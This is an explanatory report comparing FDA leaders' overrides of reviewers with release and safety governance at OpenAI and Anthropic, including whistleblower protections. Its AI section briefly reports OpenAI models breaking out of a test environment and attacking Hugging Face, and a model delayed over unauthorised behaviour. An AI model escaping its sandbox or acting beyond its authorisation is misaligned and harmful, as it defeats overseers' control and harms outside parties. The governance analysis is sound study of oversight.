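Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy that gives muscle cells instructions for making a miniature version of the protein dystrophin. In Sarepta's first placebo-controlled trial, with 41 boys, treated boys produced the protein but did not move significantly better than boys given a placebo. Boys aged four and five appeared to benefit, but reviewers distrusted a result from one subgroup and recommended against approval. They also worried that treated boys would develop antibodies that could prevent them from receiving a better gene therapy later.

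Peter Marks overruled the FDA's reviewers in June 2023 and approved Elevidys for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. He argued that boys lose muscle permanently while they wait for more evidence.

A larger trial of 125 boys then missed its main goal. Treated boys scored 0.65 points higher than the placebo group on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that chance could explain. They did better on some secondary measures, such as how quickly they stood up from the floor. Marks relied on these results in June 2024, when he again overruled reviewers and gave Elevidys full approval for boys aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

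By June 2025, two teenage boys in the group Marks had added in 2024, those who could no longer walk, had died of acute liver failure after treatment. That July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, then let it resume them for boys who could walk. In November the agency added a boxed warning about liver failure and removed the approval for those who could not walk.

The label had warned of liver injury from the start, so when the reviewers doubted the benefit, they also doubted whether that risk was worth taking. Sarepta has since been testing whether extra immune-suppressing treatment makes Elevidys safer for boys who cannot walk. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) expected 12-week results from the full group in early 2027.

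### Overrides since 2025

Marks left in March 2025 after clashing with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., over vaccines. His successor, Vinay Prasad, had publicly criticised the Elevidys approvals. Prasad also overruled reviewers, but he did so to restrict products rather than approve them.

In 2025 he limited new Covid vaccines to older people and those at higher risk from the disease, although reviewers had recommended wider use. He argued that healthy younger people might gain little and that the vaccines can inflame the heart in rare cases, especially in young men. Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), an opinion article co-written by former FDA drug-safety official Michael Blum, objected that no new data supported the restrictions.

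Blum and his co-author also criticised a voucher programme that promises decisions within one or two months on products the commissioner considers national priorities. The programme moves decisions from the usual reviewers to multidisciplinary panels, which may lack expertise in the disease. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre in late 2025, warned that it could expose approvals to political influence.

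Pazdur was one of many leaders to leave. Tracy Beth Høeg, who became acting head in December 2025, was the drug centre's fifth leader that year, according to NSF's *Tracy Beth Høeg Named Acting US FDA CDER Director* (2025). The agency also lost many staff, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported more than 1,000 vacancies by November 2026. New leaders may not have the experience to know when to overrule reviewers, who may not be confident enough to resist if they are new too.

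FDA commissioner Marty Makary resigned on 12 May 2026. He later accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026). Gardner (2026) reported in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* that in November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace Makary, Heidi Overton, who had lost support in the Senate.

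George Tidmarsh, who led the FDA's drug centre for three months in 2025, resigned that November while facing accusations that he had solicited a bribe and used his office to pursue a personal vendetta. In a lawsuit filed in late October 2026, he alleges that Prasad solicited defamatory claims that led the FDA to put him on leave, according to BioCentury's *Former CDER Director Tidmarsh says Prasad orchestrated ouster*. He makes this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that he believes it but does not know it at first hand. Prasad's role has not been confirmed, and the allegation does not show that either man overruled a scientific review.

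### When the leader gives the warning

On 28 November 2025 Prasad told his staff in a memo that Covid vaccines had killed at least ten American children. He said the figure came from a review of 96 reported deaths and that the true number was probably higher. The memo did not give the children's ages, their medical histories or the reasons for linking each death to a vaccine. Prasad used the finding to justify stricter rules for vaccine trials, and told staff who did not accept his principles to resign.

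The vaccines can inflame the heart, so they may have caused some of those deaths. But a death after vaccination can have another cause, and outsiders could not check the ten cases. Twelve former FDA commissioners publicly criticised the memo. Career staff later reached a lower estimate, reportedly between zero and seven, depending on how certain the link had to be.

Prasad, like Graham, warned of deaths that he thought the FDA had ignored. But Graham was a subordinate who published his methods and had to persuade others. Prasad's warning received less scrutiny before he acted than Graham's did, although it needed more because Prasad could change policy himself.

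In the dispute over Tzield, a diabetes drug, an FDA leader was also more cautious than the agency's scientists. Its maker, Sanofi, wanted to sell it to people who had already developed full type 1 diabetes. The FDA delayed its decision in January 2026 after reports of two seizures, a blood clot and a death, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*. Sanofi replied that it had not established a causal link between Tzield and the death, and that the drug had no known link to clots or seizures, according to Close Concerns' *FDA delays priority review of Sanofi’s Tzield (teplizumab) for stage 3 T1D*. PharmaSource's *FDA Shakeup Continues* reported that FDA scientists recommended approval but Høeg disagreed.

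On 15 May the FDA emailed staff that Høeg's deputy, Michael Davis, would replace her (Associated Press, 2026). Fox News' *Second FDA executive departing organization in less than a week* reported her saying that she had been fired after refusing to sign a resignation letter and that the order had come from far above. Four weeks later, under new leaders, the FDA approved the new use of Tzield.

The timing does not prove that she lost her job over the drug. She had worked closely with Makary, who had resigned three days earlier, and the acting head of the biologics centre was dismissed at about the same time. The approval does not prove her wrong either, because a few reports of harm are too little evidence to show whether she was right about the drug.

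### How often do reviewers disagree, and who wins?

Famous disputes do not show how common overrides are. MacGregor and colleagues (2020) examined the FDA's published reviews of new drugs approved between 2011 and 2015 and found recorded disagreement among reviewers in about a quarter of them. This does not mean leaders overruled staff that often, because reviewers from different disciplines also disagree with one another.

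The study cannot show who usually prevails when reviewers and their managers disagree about approving a drug. At the time, the FDA published full reviews only for drugs it approved, so the sample included reviewers who had opposed approval and lost, but not those who had persuaded their managers to reject a drug.

Advisory committee votes are easier to count because they are public. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA departed from 22% of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee. It was therefore unusual for leaders to approve eteplirsen and aducanumab after committees had rejected them. Unger told Woodcock that, as far as he knew, no head of the drug centre had previously overruled both a review team and a committee on whether a drug worked.

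### The case for overrides

When statisticians and doctors disagree, someone has to decide. Each group sees only part of the question, and a reviewer who handles one disease may not notice that colleagues apply a looser standard to another. Woodcock had 30 years' experience at the FDA and thought the new-drug office was too conservative about accelerated approval. She also complained that it had never issued clear guidance on how large an effect was enough. If she was right, overruling one team was a way to make standards more consistent across diseases.

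An override can also protect patients from a dangerous drug. In the late 1990s, a medical officer in the new-drug office wanted Propulsid withdrawn, and a director willing to overrule the division could have withdrawn it years earlier. Graham wanted someone with the power to overrule the officials who had approved Vioxx. If leaders had lacked that power, the dissenters of 2004 would have had even fewer people to appeal to.

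One argument for letting political appointees decide is that voters can hold the president responsible for them. Califf thought decisions on single drugs belonged to career staff, who are less exposed to political pressure. Woodcock was a career official, but patient groups and members of Congress still lobbied her intensely.

The timing of an override may matter more than the decision-maker's rank. The board that heard Unger's appeal accepted that centre heads should settle disputes, but only after the reviewers had finished their work. If a leader announces a decision before then, reviewers have less reason to look for evidence against it, and the leader loses independent advice that could have exposed a mistake. Unger's appeal also needed someone other than Woodcock to judge the science. An outside panel could have done that within weeks, and its report would have been useful even if Woodcock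 had then overruled it.

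## Which of these weaknesses do safety teams in AI companies share?

The companies that build the most capable AI models employ safety teams to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release. These teams test, for example, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. Like the FDA's drug-safety office in 2004, they may find a danger but lack the authority to act on it themselves.

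Two leading developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have published rules for these decisions. Neither company presents its rules as a version of drug regulation, so the comparison with the FDA comes from outside the companies.

### Who decides on a release?

At OpenAI, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews each major new model before release. It receives a report on what the model can do and, if the model has crossed a danger threshold, another on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a chosen delegate makes the final decision. The company's leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by stalling. The board of directors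 can reverse a decision.

The group is therefore advisory, as the drug-safety office was. But it reviews every model that the framework covers without having to be asked, and in doubtful cases it decides whether a model is covered. The FDA's safety division, by contrast, chose the subject of only 7% of its consults.

Anthropic gives one safety official a share in the decision. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, company experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. This is closer to the joint authority that the Institute of Medicine wanted for the FDA's two offices. However, the policy has no procedure for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer, and its governance rules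 do not cover who appoints or can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can do both, the officer has less than an equal say.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the board's members, receive the decision afterwards. A Risk Report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway.

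| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can the safety side block it? | No, it can only advise | The officer shares the decision; no published rule for a deadlock |
| Who sets the safety questions? | The framework lists the main dangers; the advisory group can ask for deeper tests | The policy lists the main dangers; company experts draft the assessment |
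| Who controls money and computing power? | The company's leaders; amount not public | The officer oversees whether resources are sufficient; amount not public |
| Who may publish the findings? | The company, which may summarise or redact them | The company, which must disclose that a redaction exists; outside reviewers publish their own comments |
| Does anyone record advice and replies? | The group's decisions and reasons, yes; leaders' replies to it not public | Staff criticisms go to the board and Trust; replies to them not public |
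| Who re-examines a model after release? | The company, which considers every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models | The company, in a report every three to six months; sometimes outside reviewers |

Neither company has published a rule that its leaders must respond in writing to advice they reject, as FDA decision-makers have had to do since 2010. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, comes closest. In it, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, taking the advisory group's recommendations into account. That record could still leave a dissenter's objection unanswered.

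Anthropic's staff are better placed to notice if the company misrepresents the evidence. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and the company's other regular staff receive a version with few redactions. The FDA's outside advisers had no such access in February 2004, when managers kept Mosholder's analysis of antidepressants off the advisers' agenda. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations, except for highly sensitive information.

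Both companies also re-examine their own decisions, which was Graham's main complaint about the FDA's new-drug office. OpenAI's reviews can follow a serious incident, a change in how people use the model, or further training that makes it more capable. These are sensible triggers, but in each case the company that released the model judges whether its earlier conclusion still holds.

### Thresholds the companies can rewrite

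The AI companies are ahead of the FDA of 2004 in having written criteria for when to act on a risk. The FDA had none for requiring a boxed warning or withdrawing a drug. OpenAI's framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

The thresholds appear to have had some effect in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning training run while it improved its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

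But a company can change the limits it sets for itself. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, the most dangerous category. It was still preparing the new version in August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, applied the existing framework to the first model the company placed in that category. OpenAI was therefore still revising its rules for Critical models when it needed them.

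Anthropic made a larger change. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the stricter industry-wide standard by itself. It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

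That argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not remove the danger from its rivals' models. It also weakens a safety team's position, because a manager can accept that a model is dangerous and still have a reason to release it. Anthropic requires approval from its board and Trust when it relies heavily on this reasoning. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

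Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were small, and at least one strengthened outside control. According to Anthropic's log of changes (2026), since April the Trust can request an external review and must approve the reviewers. The board must approve every revision. By contrast, the FDA cannot repeal the law that sets its duties, and it must usually invite public comment before changing its regulations.

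### Who keeps the safety team together?

The FDA's drug-safety office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work at a similar or faster rate. In 2024 it dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and it later dissolved its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence. CTech reports that OpenAI also dissolved a mission alignment team.

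In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The reported disbanding came weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that strong research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

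The two accounts overlap more than the headline suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that nobody disputes the main change, which is that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. The man who had run Preparedness since February moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves. Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety, left when the company merged safety back into research in July. People can leave or change jobs for many reasons, but a new head of safety has to learn about disputes already under way, as the FDA's directors did.

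There is a reasonable case for spreading safety work across product teams. A central team can write warnings that the engineers never read, while a biologist who sits with the people building a model may get a problem fixed the same day. FDA staff similarly complained that consults disappeared into a "black hole". But when the work is spread out, no single team sees all the risks together, and a specialist inside a product team has a manager who wants the product finished.

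Safety work at an AI company also competes with the product for computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20%. If every training run needs 20% more computing, a company with a fixed number of chips can do about a sixth less of everything else. At the FDA, a thorough safety review did not use the equipment needed to make the drug. OpenAI's decision to accept this overhead is better evidence of commitment to safety than a promise would be, though its leaders could reverse it.

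### Disputes and dismissals since 2024

The best-known early dispute concerned the right to speak after leaving. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former AI company staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) retell the episode in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* and argue that the problem has continued.

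A recent example is a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, a few weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

In June a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued it in a California state court. He alleges that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he now runs an AI safety think tank. His complaint gives only his side and does not establish why he lost his job.

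Three more OpenAI employees said in October that the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI replied that they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Both sides could be partly right, because someone who wants to prove a danger may share documents that an employer is entitled to protect. The FDA's dispute with its device scientists began in much the same way, but an inspector general and Congress obtained the agency's records and published much of what they found. Nobody has an equivalent duty to investigate a dismissal at an AI company, so the facts may stay private unless a case reaches court.

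These cases are even less representative than the FDA's. Two of the three employers' explanations concern personal conduct or confidentiality, which outsiders cannot check, and xAI's reasons are for the court to decide. A safety researcher who quietly persuades a manager leaves no public record either.

One success did become public on 28 September, when OpenAI said it was delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its own researchers had voiced. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also had a reason to appear careful, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, but it still postponed an imminent release.

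### What the law protects

Staff at AI companies have no civil-service protection and cannot take a retaliation claim to the federal bodies that hear FDA employees' cases. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law, and the 2024 letter objected that many of the dangers its signatories feared were not yet illegal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has forbidden large developers to punish certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It also covers reports that the company has broken the act. The largest developers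 must run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the most serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds the same evidence may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

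The definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Vioxx probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, but it would not have met this definition because they occurred in separate patients over five years. An employee who found that a chatbot slightly raised the risk of suicide among millions of users would have the same difficulty, and would instead need to show that the company had broken some law.

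New York gives AI workers a place to report, but this does not by itself protect them. In September 2026, the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

A federal law would cover staff in every state. Senator Grassley, who had taken up Graham's case two decades earlier, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May with senators from both parties. The bill would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or "AI violations", which include failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken. That wording is close to the clause that FDA reviewers rely on, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

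Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) describes a bill under which workers could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had backed the bill and that Senator Grassley wanted to counter severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage disclosures. Sayidali and her co-authors want Congress to broaden the protections.

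The bill had not left its first committee by June 2026, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In the European Union, staff can write directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models. The office opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The general whistleblower directive was due to cover reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. The directive protects people who report breaches of law, so it may not protect an employee whose objection is purely scientific. FDA reviewers have faced a similar problem.

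### Outside reviewers and withheld evidence

An outside reviewer can raise an objection without risking a job at the company. Anthropic aims to have independent experts comment publicly on its Risk Reports. It is required to do so only if the Trust asks, or if the report covers models that could largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They cannot reveal confidential details, but they can publish their disagreements and judge whether the redactions are justified.

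Anthropic may withhold from reviewers only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights. It may cut much more from the public version, including trade secrets and anything somebody could use to cause harm.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report, and after seeing them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would have been too reassured. This resembles the 2003 meeting on Ketek, where the FDA's advisers voted without knowing about fraud in the main safety study. But Anthropic let a critic see the withheld evidence and say publicly that it mattered.

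The timing limits what a review like this can change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first approve the report, and the company then sends it to the board and Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have about 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the board sees a report, but does not yet require this. FDA advisory committees have their faults, but they usually meet before the agency decides.

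### Where the comparison breaks down

Safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the Merck scientists who studied Vioxx more than they resemble FDA reviewers, because they work for the company that makes the product. Patients in 2004 had two safeguards, the company's own researchers and the FDA. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so an AI company's internal decision matters more than Merck's did. Giving a safety team a veto would strengthen the internal safeguard but would not add an external one.

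Daniel Carpenter, whose research found more safety problems among drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines, has also studied whether governments could license advanced AI models as they license drugs. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell thought that simply copying drug licensing would work badly. A drug is a fixed substance, but a model's behaviour changes with further training and with the tools people connect to it. The possible harms are also much harder to specify in advance and can spread beyond the users, and many organisations take part in building and deploying one system. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out licensing, and suggested that regulators could learn from better tests and from other kinds of AI rules.

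Safety staff at an AI company often help to build the product, whereas nobody in the FDA's drug-safety office had helped to invent Vioxx. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, and the people who design a safeguard may later judge whether it works. This involvement helps them understand the model better, but it can also give them the parental attachment that Graham saw in the new-drug office. Many also own shares in their employer, as Kokotajlo did, and could lose money if a release is late. The FDA restricts its employees from owning shares in the companies it regulates.

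AI also has no public record on the scale of the FDA's adverse event reports. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office within 15 days, the same deadline drug companies have for reporting serious unexpected harm. But the law covers only a few extreme kinds of incident, and the reports are confidential. Press accounts such as *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) mention individual cases that researchers have documented, but these cannot show how often such incidents happen.

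An AI company could in principle know more than the FDA did. It can record how people use a model on its own servers, whereas the FDA depended on doctors to send in reports. For harms spread across many users, it could estimate excess cases much as Graham did, if it also knew what had happened to those users and to similar people who did not use the model. It can also change or withdraw a model on its servers within hours, without spending 14 months arguing over a label. These advantages help outsiders only if the company shares the data and chooses to act, and it cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded.

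Graham and his managers could count heart attacks among Vioxx users, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no baseline rate. Suppose a release might cause a disaster 1,000 times as bad as a delay, and the delay would prevent it. Under the rule for acting on uncertain evidence, delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.1%. No test can measure a probability that small with any confidence, so two honest people could estimate it at 0.01% and 1% and reach opposite decisions. Waiting ten years would not settle who was right, because even if the risk were 1%, the disaster usually wouldn't happen.
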